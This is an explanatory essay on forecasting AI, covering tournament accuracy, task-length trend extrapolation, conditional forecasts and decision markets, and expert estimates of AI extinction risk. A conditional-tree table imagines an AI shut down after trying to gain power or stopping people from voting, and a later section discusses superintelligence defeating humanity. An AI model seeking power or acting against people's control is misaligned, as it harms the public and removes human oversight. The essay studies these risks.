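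In late 2024 and early 2025, 421 people, mostly fairly junior AI professionals, forecast where AI would stand at the end of 2025. Epoch AI reports that their median forecast for FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics problems, was 40%, and the best score was 40.7%. Assuming no change would have given a forecast of 2%, or 24% for anyone who answered after OpenAI announced its o3 model. On RE-Bench, a set of machine learning research problems, they forecast 1.1 and the result was 1.13, where 1 is the level of a human expert. They underestimated the score on a test of hacking skills (62% against an actual 82%) and the combined revenue of three AI companies ($16 billion against an actual $30.4 billion). On most of the tests, forecasts made about a year ahead were clearly more accurate than assuming no change.

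Forecasters did worse in an earlier prize tournament on the prediction site Metaculus. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) scored 69 questions from it. The site's combined forecast beat a uniform spread over the possible answers on about 70% of them, but only narrowly overall, and it did worse than the site's average on other subjects. Its accuracy did not clearly differ between questions that took less than a year to settle and those that took about two.

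In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, 169 people forecast slightly further ahead. They worked through the questions in stages over several months, partly in teams, and were rewarded for accuracy and for explanations that improved other people's forecasts. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025) scored the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. Superforecasters and subject experts were about equally accurate overall, and both were much more accurate than educated members of the public.

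Both groups underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more than experts. The Forecasting Research Institute checked what probabilities they had given to the actual results on three AI tests, covering competition mathematics, general knowledge and reading long texts. Experts had given 21%, 25% and 44%, and superforecasters 9%, 7% and 20%. Including the Mathematical Olympiad gold medal, which both groups had thought very unlikely by 2025, the averages are 24.6% for experts and 9.7% for superforecasters. The four misses probably have a common cause, because a general improvement in language models would raise all four results, so they are weaker evidence than four unrelated mistakes would be.

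The same people were too optimistic about climate technology, so they were not cautious about all new technology. For the 2024 price of hydrogen made with renewable electricity, the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 a kilogram and the experts' was $3.50, but the actual price was $7.50. They also expected machines to remove at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as the machines actually removed.

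Individual forecasters in the tournament did not beat the trend rule, so by that baseline their horizon was less than three years. The 38 questions covered several subjects, and the horizon for AI alone could be longer or shorter.

Nobody can yet score the tournament's forecasts for 2050 or 2100, so the organisers gave people points for predicting what other participants would say. Rose Hadshar, writing with the institute, warns that there is too little evidence to know whether people who are good at this are also accurate over decades. The superforecasters scored higher mainly because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, a fairly small group who often discuss forecasts with each other. Accuracy on the first 38 questions did not correlate with any particular view of long-term risk, so it gives little guidance on whose long-range forecasts to trust.

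The Forecasting Research Institute now also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which surveys experts, superforecasters and the public in regular waves. It does not seem to have published overall accuracy scores for the panel, but the forecasters have already done badly on some questions. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that in late 2025 the median expert expected the best AI to solve 14% of a set of very hard programming problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. A commenter pointed out that the set had only 15 problems, so 33% means five of them, but the model still reached the level forecast for 2030 about five years early.

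In spring 2026, the panel forecast the longest programming task that AI would complete with 80% success by the end of the year. The Forecasting Research Institute reports median forecasts of 3.4 hours for experts and 3.5 hours for superforecasters. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes.

The biggest miss concerned the Millennium Prize Problems, famous mathematics problems that each carry a million-dollar prize. In September 2026 OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem, which its AI agents had found. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reported that the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve one, or substantially help to, by 2040. If the chance is the same each year for 15 years, that is about 6% a year (1 − 0.94¹⁵ ≈ 0.6). In a December 2024 survey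 that Todd cites, the median AI researcher expected AI to solve a problem of this kind in about 2054.

Forecasters did little better when the event was closer. Alexander reports that in early summer 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance of AI solving a Millennium problem that year. AI solved one a few months later, so they were wrong in much the same way as the researchers who had forecast nearly two years ahead. Unlikely events sometimes happen even when the forecast was reasonable, but this forecast fits the wider pattern of underestimating AI.

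Underestimating progress year after year is a bias, which is a different problem from reaching a horizon. A forecaster who always underestimates progress by a similar amount still provides useful information, and readers can correct for the error. Todd suggests a similar correction for the heads of AI companies. When they said something would happen in six months, a range of 6 to 18 months would have been about right. But the correction can stop working if the pace of progress changes.

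### Why error grows with distance

Many dates for advanced AI come from extending a trend, and METR's task length measure is a common choice. The AI Futures Project admits that it has flaws but considers it the best single piece of evidence for forecasting when AI will automate coding. Suppose that AI can now complete tasks that take a person *L*₀ hours, that this length doubles every *D* months, and that the forecaster cares about tasks of *L* hours. The wait is then

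months to wait = *D* × log₂(*L* / *L*₀)

The logarithm is the number of doublings still to go. As an illustration, suppose the present task length is one hour and the target is 6,000 hours, about three years of full-time work. Reaching it takes 12.6 doublings, or 69 months at 5.5 months each. Lowering the target to 2,000 hours, or one working year, and the doubling time to four months reduces the wait to 44 months. Daniel Kokotajlo made both changes in early 2026. In this example, they bring the date forward by just over two years, with about 19 months coming from the doubling time and 6 from the target. The AI Futures Project's actual model has many more parts, and Kokotajlo's median moved by about a year and a half.

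A change in the doubling time matters much less for a target that is close.

| Target | Doublings from one hour | Wait if each takes 5.5 months | Wait if each takes 4 months | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 hours | 3 | 16.5 months | 12 months | 4.5 months |
| 2,000 hours | 11.0 | 60 months | 44 months | 16 months |
| 6,000 hours | 12.6 | 69 months | 50 months | 19 months |

The error in a forecast date is the error in the doubling time multiplied by the number of doublings left. A doubling time of 5.5 months makes the wait 37.5% longer than one of four months, however many doublings are left. But someone planning for 2030 cares about the error in months and years, which grows with each doubling.

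Random variation does less harm than an error in the trend. Suppose that the doubling time averages 5.5 months, but individual doublings vary independently with a standard deviation of about two months. These variations partly cancel, so the uncertainty grows with the square root of the number of doublings, from about 3.5 months after three doublings to 7 months after 12.6. An error in the average doesn't cancel, so although the two kinds of error are of similar size for a close target, the error in the trend is far larger for a distant one. If the trend has changed, forecasters can't remove this error by collecting more data, because they must still decide which data to use. Todd says that in early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, and that several forecasts in Todd's own record were too slow because they assumed a rate between the older and newer ones.

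The formula can also help judge other people's dates. In the spring 2026 survey, the median expert gave a 50% chance that AI would complete eight-hour tasks with 80% success by 2030. The best result when the survey opened was 1.5 hours, so eight hours was 2.4 doublings away. Even if 2030 means the start of that year, each doubling would have to take about 18 months, more than three times as long as the doubling times the AI Futures Project was using. The median superforecaster said 2028. Both dates are later than the recent trend would give, though some of these people may have had good reasons to expect a slowdown.

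### What the trend leaves out

This calculation is simpler than any real model of AI progress, and the largest uncertainties are outside it.

If AI speeds up AI research, each doubling may be faster than the one before. Suppose the first doubling takes 5.5 months and each later one takes 5% less time than the last. AI would then reach a target three doublings away less than a month earlier than on the steady trend, but it would reach the 6,000-hour target about 17 months earlier, after 52 months instead of 69. Such a mild acceleration would be very hard to distinguish from ordinary variation in the early data, so forecasters could agree about everything measured so far and still disagree by more than a year about when AI will reach the 6,000-hour target.

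Deliberate slowdowns would have the opposite effect, delaying AI's arrival. Governments or companies could halt development for a time, and we can't predict whether they will from a graph of past task lengths. A more distant target also leaves more years in which they might do so. Forecasts that assume the fastest feasible pace exclude this possibility, so they are conditional on no slowdown.

It is also uncertain how long a task an automated programmer must be able to handle. Raising the requirement from 2,000 to 6,000 hours delays the forecast date by only 6 to 9 months, because tripling the length adds just 1.6 doublings. But if the requirement could be anywhere between 100 and 100,000 hours, the range spans ten doublings, or 55 months at the slower rate, even if the trend is known perfectly. A single model led Kokotajlo to cut the requirement sharply, which suggests that there is no firm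 way to settle it. It is also possible that no task length is enough, because a long test can still be tidier than real work.

### No single number of years

Nobody can defend a single number of years as the horizon for AI forecasts. To measure a horizon, researchers need many similar events with known outcomes at each lead time, and AGI is one event that may not have happened yet. Existing measures of forecast accuracy cover easier or narrower questions. For test scores, they support a horizon of more than a year when forecasts are compared with a baseline of no change, and perhaps under three years when the baseline is a continuation of the trend. Good forecasters did badly on firsts, such as the solution of a famous mathematics problem, even when forecasting only a few months ahead. The nuclear study is a reason not to assume that distant dates can never be forecast, but its experts were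 forecasting a technology that already existed.

A forecast may also have skill without giving a usable date. Tetlock and colleagues compare long-range forecasters to structural engineers, who can't say when a particular house will slide down a hill but can use the slope, soil and foundations to estimate how quickly the risk builds up. Probabilities for AGI by 2030, 2040 and 2050 could be useful in the same way, even if the most likely year is close to a guess.

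For forecasts based on a trend, the number of doublings left is a better guide to reliability than the number of years. Three years contain about 6.5 doublings if each takes 5.5 months, but nine if each takes four months. A forecaster who can reliably forecast only a fixed number of doublings can therefore forecast fewer years ahead when AI progress speeds up.

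## What a conditional forecast says and how it can be checked

A conditional forecast gives the probability of a consequence in the futures where its trigger occurs, and ignores all the others. Imagine 100 equally likely worlds. The trigger, E, happens in 20 of them, and the consequence, C, also happens in 6 of those 20. In 2 more worlds, C happens without E. The conditional forecast is

P(C|E) = P(C and E) / P(E) = 6/20 = 30%

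The unconditional forecast, P(C), covers worlds with and without AGI and comes to 8%. Someone who puts the chance of mass unemployment at 8% may agree completely with someone who puts it at 30% if AGI arrives, because both numbers can follow from the same beliefs.

Logicians often read "if E, then C" as meaning only that either E does not happen or C does. That is true in 86 of the worlds, the 6 where both happen and the 80 where E does not. Unlike P(C|E), the probability of this claim can rise just because E becomes less likely. If E happened in only one world, and C did not happen there, the claim would be true in the other 99 worlds even though P(C|E) would be zero. Someone who thinks AGI is nearly impossible can therefore make almost any claim of this kind about its effects and expect to be right.

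The definition also limits which forecasts are consistent with each other. Anyone who gives the trigger a 50% chance, and the consequence a 30% chance if the trigger occurs, must give the consequence at least a 15% chance overall. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) asked skilled forecasters about the risks of AI, and many of them struggled at first to give answers that obeyed this rule.

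### Evidence and cause

P(C|E) is the probability of C once we learn that E has happened. A government deciding whether to bring E about needs to know the probability of C if it does so, which statisticians write as P(C|do(E)). Learning that E has happened can raise the probability of C even when bringing E about would lower it.

Suppose that 20 of the 100 worlds are frightening, with AI systems already misbehaving badly and a 50% chance of disaster. In the 80 calm worlds the chance is 5%. An international treaty would cut the risk by a fifth in either kind of world, to 40% in a frightening one and 4% in a calm one. But governments sign a treaty only when they are frightened, and even then in only 10 of the 20 frightening worlds.

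| | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|
| Worlds where governments sign the treaty | 40% |
| Worlds where they do not | 10% |
| All worlds, if nobody ever signed | 14% |
| All worlds, if everybody always signed | 11.2% |

News of the treaty should make a forecaster much more worried, because it shows that the world is one of the frightening ones. But the treaty itself reduces the risk, and a politician who mistook the top two rows for the effect of signing would wrongly reject it.

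The bias can also run the other way. In *My AI Opinions* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander gives a 40% chance that the United States and China will agree to a well-designed pause in AI development while people could still stop an AI that wanted to eliminate them. Alexander had previously put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 20%. If a pause removed the danger entirely and were equally likely in safe and dangerous worlds, the risk would fall to 12% (60% of 20%). Alexander keeps it at about 20%, partly because a pause may only postpone the danger, and partly because pauses are more likely in worlds that were safer anyway, where AI arrives later and with more warning. A pause agreement could therefore be a good or bad sign, depending on why governments make it.

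Alexander also asks a causal question, and says so. If the United States decided today that it wanted a pause and approached China, Alexander thinks there is a 15% chance that the talks would produce a good one. The estimate assumes that the Trump administration changes its mind without anything happening to cause it. If the administration really did change its mind, something alarming would probably have happened first, and China might then be more willing to agree.

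### The dispute over conditional markets

People can also bet on conditional forecasts. The economist Robin Hanson explains how in *Conditional Markets*, using the example of a troop movement. One contract pays $1 if the United States moves troops and there is a war, and another pays $1 if it moves troops, whether or not there is a war. If the first costs 6 cents and the second 20 cents, traders think there is a 30% chance of war given a troop movement. A similar pair of contracts gives the chance of war without a troop movement, so the two can be compared. A simpler method is to take bets on war and refund them if the troops don't move.

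Hanson proposed using such markets to make decisions. In "futarchy", the version for governments, voters choose the goals and the government adopts whichever policies the markets predict will achieve them.

The pseudonymous blogger Dynomight, in *Prediction market does not imply causation*, objects that these markets have the same problems as studies that observe people without running an experiment. *Prediction Markets are Confounded* made a similar argument in 2015. Dynomight's later essay *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* gives the example of Tesla's board considering whether to fire Elon Musk. Traders might think a new chief executive would do slightly better, but have also heard a rumour that the chair hates Musk and wants to ruin the company. Firing Musk would make the rumour more believable, so traders would bet on a lower share price if he goes, even though they think firing him would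 in itself raise it.

Hanson accepts in *Decision Selection Bias* that a market's conditional estimate can differ from the causal one. The disagreement is about whether careful design can prevent this. In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, he traces the problem to cases where new information comes out after traders set a price and decision-makers then act on that information. He proposes letting insiders trade and announcing the time of the decision just beforehand, so that prices already reflect what the decision-makers know.

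Dynomight devised a test with two coins. Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B is a trick coin with a 59% chance of always landing heads and a 41% chance of always landing tails. Traders bet on heads for each coin, the organiser flips whichever coin has the higher price, and bets on the other are refunded. Coin A is the better choice for anyone who has to choose now. But suppose that traders will find out what kind of coin B is before the market closes. If it always lands tails, its price will collapse and they will get their money back. Someone who pays *x* dollars for a contract on B therefore expects to receive

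0.59 × $1 + 0.41 × *x*

which is more than *x* at any price below $1. Traders should bid B far above 59 cents, and they did. When a user of the prediction site Manifold ran the experiment, the price of B rose to about 90 cents, according to *Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate*.

The Manifold article calls the set-up artificial, since real decisions rarely come with exact odds and a scheduled revelation. Hanson agrees that the price is badly biased, but points out that the experiment follows the sequence that should be avoided. If nobody knows when the decision will be made, Hanson would open a market just before each time it might be made, with "wait" as one of the options.

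*Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern* argues that this still isn't enough. Suppose a market must decide whether to build a half-billion-dollar bronze bull in Times Square as a monument to prosperity. Traders know the bull is a waste of money, but they expect the market to approve it only if the economy is strong. Bets on "approve" therefore pay out in good times, so their price rises and the market approves the bull. Insiders have no secret to reveal, because the bias comes from what traders expect of each other. The example works only if traders share that belief. The essay concedes that they might equally see the bull as a sign of desperation, and then the market would reject it. The example is therefore better evidence that such markets can go wrong than that they usually will.

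The same essay's real-world evidence is weak. Ford once let employees bet on whether customers would like new car features if the company tested them. Cowgill and Zitzewitz found that contracts with low and middling prices were priced far too high. The essay's suggested explanation is that traders treated Ford's decision to test a feature as a sign that the feature was good. But Ford later said that some of the features were never shown to customers. If the company refunded the bets on those features, the contracts may have looked overpriced when they were not.

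Dynomight would like more conditional markets, provided people read them as they would read observational statistics. So in AI policy, a market on "disaster if there is a treaty" could help someone prepare for a world with a treaty, but it would be a poor guide to whether to sign one.

### How long after the trigger

A conditional forecast can also be about the time between two events. Alexander defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and asks how long after AGI arrives AI will actually be doing half of them. Alexander gives a 25% chance that this "diffusion gap" will be under three years and a 50% chance that it will be under ten.

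The ten-year figure starts from the personal computer, which Alexander estimates took about 20 years to go from invaluable in most jobs to used in most jobs. AI has spread faster so far, and it might do much of the work of its own adoption, such as connecting itself to a company's systems and training staff, which computers could not do. Alexander's main reason to expect a longer gap is regulation.

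This forecast does not include a date for AGI's arrival. Alexander's median is 2034, but someone who expects AGI in 2060 could accept the same gap. A gap also does not imply that the first event causes the second. One event can reliably follow another because both depend on something else, such as the growth of computing power.

Comparing forecasts of how long after AGI two events will happen can give their order without any dates. Alexander's median forecast is that AI obviously smarter than the top human geniuses in 90% of fields will arrive four years after AGI. That is shorter than the median for diffusion, so Alexander expects superhuman AI to exist before AI of roughly human ability has finished spreading through the economy. Either could happen first, so this prediction could turn out to be wrong.

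The answer to a conditional question with a fixed deadline can still depend on when AGI arrives. One example is "If AGI arrives by 2035, will AI do half of all knowledge work by 2040?" On Alexander's figures, AI would probably reach that share if AGI arrived in 2027 and had 13 years to spread, but probably not if it arrived in 2035 and had only five. Two people who agree about how fast AI will spread could therefore give different answers because they expect AGI at different times. Asking what will happen "within five years of AGI" avoids this problem, although people then have to agree on when AGI arrived.

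### Conditions hidden inside a date

Timing forecasts often contain conditions too, and readers tend to miss them. For example, the AI Futures Project assumes the fastest technically feasible pace, but Lifland and colleagues made this explicit only in August 2026. The group's supplementary material had previously implied that its dates allowed for deliberate slowdowns, but the forecasters admitted that they had not thought much about this and that some of them had explicitly assumed the opposite. Earlier forecasts that appeared side by side may therefore have been based on different assumptions about slowdowns.

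The condition matters more when the forecaster thinks it might fail. Alexander's dates assume no nuclear war or similar catastrophe and no international pause on AI research, yet Alexander gives a 40% chance of a pause. That figure can't simply be combined with the dates, because it covers pauses at any time up to the point of no return, which could be years after AGI. But suppose there is a 20% chance that a pause or a catastrophe prevents AGI from arriving before 2034. Alexander's 50% chance by 2034 then becomes

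0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 0% = 40%

and the median moves later. A government planning for what will actually happen needs the 40%. A government deciding whether to seek a pause needs the 50%, since that is closer to what it would face if it did nothing.

Hidden conditions also make a date harder to score. In November, Lifland and colleagues gave 2027 as the date for AI able to replace human researchers, assuming "no substantial deliberate slowdown". If such AI arrives in 2028 after a three-month pause at one company, the forecasters and their critics could reasonably disagree about whether the pause was substantial. If it was, the condition was not met, and the forecast cannot be scored as right or wrong.

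### A date built from ten steps

Some forecasters state their conditions explicitly and use them to calculate the date. The best-known example for AI is Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023), which they entered in a contest whose judges had put the chance of AGI by 2043 at between about 10% and 45%. They define transformative AGI as AI that can do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less and is already in use on a large scale. They list ten steps that must all happen by 2043 and estimate the probability of each, assuming the earlier steps have succeeded.

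| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| Someone invents the algorithms | 60% |
| AI learns faster than people do | 40% |
| The cost of running it falls below $25 an hour for the work of one person | 16% |
| Cheap, capable robots are available in large numbers | 60% |
| Production of chips and electricity grows massively | 46% |
| Regulation does not derail progress | 70% |
| AI itself does not cause a delay | 90% |
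| War does not derail progress | 70% |
| Pandemics do not | 90% |
| Severe depressions do not | 95% |

The rule for a chain is

P(A and B and C …) = P(A) × P(B|A) × P(C|A and B) × …

and the ten numbers multiply to 0.4%. The arithmetic is valid, but long chains are very sensitive to small errors. Ten steps at 90% each give 35%, and ten at 80% give 11%. If the estimates were on average a fifth lower than they should be, the true answer would be about nine times higher, or nearly 4%.

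Allyn-Feuer and Sanders acknowledge that multiplying ten probabilities is "almost fated to produce low odds", and discuss two ways it could be unfair. First, the forecaster might leave out alternative routes to the same result. They reply that their steps are generic and do not assume any particular kind of algorithm. Second, the forecaster might estimate each step under today's conditions, even though the world would be very different once the earlier steps were complete. For example, once AGI exists and is cheap to run, investors have much more reason to pay for chip factories. They say they allowed for this, and that their estimate for chips and electricity would otherwise have been substantially lower. They also lowered their estimates to account for the greater risk of regulation and war in a world close to AGI.

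A harder problem is that success at one step can make up for failure at another. Suppose a building project has five independent parts, each with an even chance of costing less than expected. The chance that all five cost less than expected is 1 in 32, but the chance that the whole project does is around one half, because savings on some parts can offset overruns on others. AI development has similar trade-offs. Better algorithms reduce the number of chips needed, and very capable AI that learns slowly could still be useful if it arrived early enough and had years to learn. A chain with a separate threshold for each step counts some of these successes as failures.

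The paper allows for some of this. Its 16% for running costs combines a wide range of guesses about software with a forecast for hardware, so good software can offset weak hardware within that step. Trade-offs between steps are harder to see. An AI that is cheap to run is more likely to need few chips, which should make the 46% step easier, but readers can't tell from the final figure whether the 46% fully reflects this.

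The chain still helps show where people disagree. The two steps closest to a deliberate slowdown are regulation and delay caused by AI itself. Removing both raises the result only from 0.4% to 0.6%, so the AI Futures Project's assumption of no slowdown explains very little of its disagreement with Allyn-Feuer and Sanders. Removing all five derailments raises the result to about 1%, so most of the gap must come from the technical steps and the demanding definition, which requires robots and widespread use as well as intelligence.

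### When the trigger never comes

A conditional forecast is void if its trigger does not occur. If each trigger has a 14% chance, a researcher who wants 50 results needs about 357 questions (50 / 0.14). This assumes that the questions have separate triggers. If all 357 instead depend on AGI arriving by the same date, and the chance of that is 14%, the researcher will probably get no results. If AGI does arrive by then, the researcher will get all the results together, but they will not be independent, because one surprise about AGI could affect many of them.

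Even when the trigger occurs, only some forecasts are easy to check. Official figures can show whether unemployment reached 10% within five years of AGI, but checking whether AGI raised unemployment by five percentage points also requires estimating what the rate would have been without AGI.

People also put less effort into questions that are likely to be voided. The Manifold article notes that few people will correct a wrong price if they are likely to get their money back without a profit. Suppose a contract costs 50 cents but is really worth 80. The expected profit is 60% if the bet is certain to count, but only 8.4% if it has a 14% chance of counting. A savings account that pays 4% a year returns about 22% over five years, so on a five-year question even a trader who is certain the price is wrong would expect to earn more from the savings account.

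Researchers can avoid the problem of void questions if they control whether the condition is met. *Replication Markets* (2020) faced this problem with bets on whether scientific findings would hold up when repeated, since there was money to repeat only a few studies. Its solution was to choose studies at random, give every study some chance of selection, and multiply the payoffs by the inverse of that chance. For example, a study with a 5% chance of selection pays traders 20 times the normal amount if it is chosen. Their expected payoff is then the same as if every study were repeated, so they have a reason to take every study seriously.

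Random choice can also make traders more honest when a market guides a decision. *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021) explains that if the decision-maker always picks the option with the best forecast, forecasters do not always do best by telling the truth. They can earn money only on the chosen option, so they may try to influence the choice. *Carroll Mechanisms* (2026) reports Othman and Sandholm's finding that in some of these markets a fully informed trader can profit by getting a worse option chosen. If every option has some chance of being chosen and the payoffs are scaled to account for those chances, forecasters again do best by telling the truth.

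This honesty requires the decision-maker to sometimes choose an option that looks worse, as *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) points out. Making such choices very rare creates other problems. *Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern* describes a hypothetical market on which of two companies should get a government contract. Bets count only for a random 1% of decisions, and officials otherwise follow the higher price 80% of the time. The worse company could afford to risk about 160 times the value of the contract on pushing up its own price, because it would almost never have to pay. Multiplying the payoffs would remove most of this advantage, but traders would then need enough money to cover occasional enormous losses. For the largest questions about AI, nobody can use random choice to decide whether to create AGI or sign a treaty.

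*Proxy Forecasting* suggests paying people for forecasts of something observable that stands in for the result of each option. This works only as well as the stand-in tracks that result. Another idea is to pay forecasters based on the market's own forecasts, without waiting for the outcome. According to *Carroll Mechanisms*, forecasters in such a market answer honestly only if they all start with the same beliefs and differ only in the information they have received since. People who disagree about AI often don't start with the same beliefs.

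### Conditional trees

When the final outcome is decades away, forecasters can look for earlier events that would change their minds about it. Between 2022 and 2023, McCaslin and colleagues tested a method for finding such events. The outcome was human extinction caused by AI before the end of 2100, with extinction defined as a world population below 5,000. In one-hour interviews, 21 experts and three superforecasters gave their probability of extinction and then named events, each at least 10% likely, that would change that probability a lot. The interviewers usually asked for a series of increasingly strong warning signs at three dates. These formed a "conditional tree", with a new probability of extinction at the end of each branch.

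The researchers turned the answers into 75 precise questions. Eight superforecasters spent about a minute on each question, then about 20 minutes on each of 13 shortlisted questions. The shortlist included two popular questions from Metaculus. A later survey included two more questions from the interviews. Eleven other experts each answered three or six questions chosen at random from the shortlist.

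To rank the questions, the researchers calculated how much of a person's uncertainty about extinction each answer would remove on average. The usual measure of uncertainty about an event with probability *p* is its entropy:

H(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

This is 1 when the chance is 50% and 0 when the answer is certain. The share of the uncertainty about C that E would remove is

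1 − [P(E) × H(P(C|E)) + P(not E) × H(P(C|not E))] / H(P(C))

In the example of 100 worlds, learning whether E happens moves the probability of C from 8% to either 30% or 2.5%, and removes about 23% of the uncertainty about C. Most questions in the study were much less informative.

| Event | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| By 2050, AI unintentionally kills over a million people, and experts judge that the response has not reduced the risk | 6.3% | not asked |
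| By 2030, AI systems stop many people from voting, travelling or using their money, for example | 3.6% | 1.3% |
| By 2050, developers shut down an expensive AI because it tried to gain power | 1.6% | 3.0% |
| By 2070, spending on computing for AI is high, experts think AI is very hard to align, and politicians pay too little attention | 0.5% | 10.2% |
| By 2070, no AI is both highly capable and, according to tests and experts, aligned (doing what people intend) | 0.4% | 14.7% |

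The superforecasters found questions about concrete harm most informative, while the experts learned most from whether researchers had managed to align AI. For superforecasters, the interview questions due by 2030 were on average nine times as informative as popular questions from forecasting sites. One popular question, whether an AI would pass a particular Turing test, removed only 0.3% of their uncertainty. This suggests that many of the AI milestones people like to forecast provide little evidence about whether AI is dangerous.

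The last row of the table shows how people can interpret the same trigger differently. The absence of an aligned AGI by 2070 raised the experts' estimate of extinction risk to 1.5 times its original level on average, but lowered the superforecasters' estimate to 0.8 times. The researchers think the superforecasters may have taken the absence of an aligned AGI as a sign that there would be no AGI at all. The researchers also did not limit the trees to causes. An AI that blocks people from voting could be a sign of danger without adding to it, and might even reduce the danger if it frightened governments into acting.

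The rankings are uncertain. Most of the 3.6% in the second row comes from one superforecaster, who gave that event only a 0.5% chance but expected it to raise the risk of extinction from 0.1% to 10%. The differences between the questions' scores were not statistically significant among the superforecasters. The two groups also differed in their estimates of the risk as well as in expertise, with the experts giving extinction an average chance of 17% and the superforecasters 0.25%. When seven of the superforecasters later worked through 16 combinations of four events, two had sharply raised their overall estimates, and the group's average was 0.94%. That change is larger than the effect of many of the events in the study.

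McCaslin and colleagues say that nobody knows whether people make accurate conditional forecasts, and that there is little experimental evidence on how best to ask for them. They suggest returning to the participants once the 2030 questions have answers, to see whether their estimates of extinction have changed as the participants predicted. This would test whether forecasters can predict their own changes of mind, but not whether those changes were right. The extinction question itself has to wait until 2100, and probably no one would be alive to score a "yes".

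## Why consequences might be easier to predict than dates

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares give the best-known version of the argument that AI's consequences are easier to predict than its arrival date. In the introduction to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they divide predictions into "easy calls" and "hard calls", and write that competent forecasters know the difference. They think it is fairly easy to predict that someone will eventually build a technology if the laws of physics seem to allow it, but much harder to predict when. They think it is also easy, given enough background knowledge and careful reasoning, to predict what would happen to everyone if somebody soon built superintelligence, which is AI that exceeds every human at almost every mental task. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the main passages in *Book Review*.

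In *Review: If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Steven Adler, who used to work at OpenAI, lists questions that Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares do not claim to be able to answer. These include when superintelligence will arrive, whether it will grow out of today's language models, and by what steps it would defeat people. These are hard calls because small changes in the world could completely alter the answers. An easy call, Adler explains, is a prediction about where a system ends up whichever path it takes.

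Yudkowsky has long held that few things about the future are easy to predict. In *Disjunctions, Antipredictions, Etc* (2008), he described asking whether a possibility is allowed or prohibited, instead of asking what will happen. He thought that few claims about the future had to turn out true, and that people shouldn't expect strong information about most of the future. By that standard, a forecast of human extinction needs an unusually good justification.

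The forecast is also narrower than the book's title. As Mowshowitz spells out, it covers only superintelligence built under roughly present conditions and with something close to current techniques. If engineers built it in 2080 by a method they understood well, the forecast would not apply. Mowshowitz agrees with the rest but would add "probably" before "dies".

### Accidents that the effects may not share

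The date of an invention depends on who pays for the work, whether governments interfere, and when somebody has the right idea. On the If Anyone Builds It website, Yudkowsky and Soares mention a 1903 *New York Times* article which suggested that a flying machine might take one to ten million years to develop, two months and eight days before the Wright brothers flew. An accident that delayed the invention would not have changed what an aeroplane could do, such as carry people over a mountain range.

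But a technology's effects depend on more than what it can do. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, that AI's effects also depend on people building products, adopting them and reorganising their work. For nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, electricity made little visible difference to productivity statistics. Factory owners gained much from it only after they redesigned their buildings around production lines and changed how they hired, trained and organised workers. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but so infrequently that it accounted for only 0.5–3.5% of working hours.

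Effects therefore have accidents of their own. If a trigger arrives at time *T* and its effect follows after a lag *L*, the effect arrives at *T* + *L*. When the two are independent,

Var(*T* + *L*) = Var(*T*) + Var(*L*)

where Var is the variance, the average squared distance from the mean. The date of an effect is then at least as uncertain as the date of its trigger. A conditional forecast needs only *L*, but nothing guarantees that *L* is less uncertain than *T*. In Scott Alexander's forecasts, the median wait for AGI is about eight years, and the median wait from then until AI does half of all knowledge work is ten.

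Defenders of the easy-calls argument can reply that slow adoption delays an effect but often doesn't change what it is. Factories did eventually gain from electricity. Someone who predicted this in 1882 without giving a date would have been right, though they probably would not have foreseen the new factory layouts.

A stronger reply, from Yudkowsky and Soares, is that a superintelligence could act for itself without anyone adopting it, so slow companies and cautious regulators would not hold it back. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call this kind of view technological determinism, and observe that many heads of AI companies share it with some of the industry's strongest critics. They give the example of medicine, where AI may speed up the discovery of drugs but clinical trials take years. If they are right, the effects of AI depend on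 more chance events than its arrival does, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares's view implies that the most important effect depends on almost none.

### Many paths to one end

We can predict that an ice cube dropped into hot water will melt, even though nobody can predict the path of a single molecule. A 20-gram cube contains nearly 10²⁴ molecules, and random variations in their motion almost cancel out. The relative size of these variations shrinks with the square root of the number of molecules, to about one part in a trillion, so the forecast doesn't require knowing how each molecule moves.

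People's behavior does not average out as well as that of molecules, because there are far fewer people, they copy each other, and one government's decision can affect everybody. The ice cube example shows that an unpredictable path can lead to a predictable end, but it is not evidence that AI is such a case.

Chess is a closer comparison because it involves an opponent that makes choices. Someone who could predict every move of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov, could play as well as Deep Blue by making those moves. Its programmers couldn't play that well, so they couldn't have foreseen its exact moves, but they still knew that it would try to win. Arbital uses the term *Vingean uncertainty*, after the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge, for how we become less sure of a program's actions and surer of their final result as the program gets better.

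The Elo formula, which chess organisations use to rate players, makes the same point with numbers. If a win counts as 1 and a draw as ½, the stronger player's expected score is

1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

where *d* is the gap between the players' ratings. A gap of 800 points gives an expected score of 0.99. The calculation does not include any moves.

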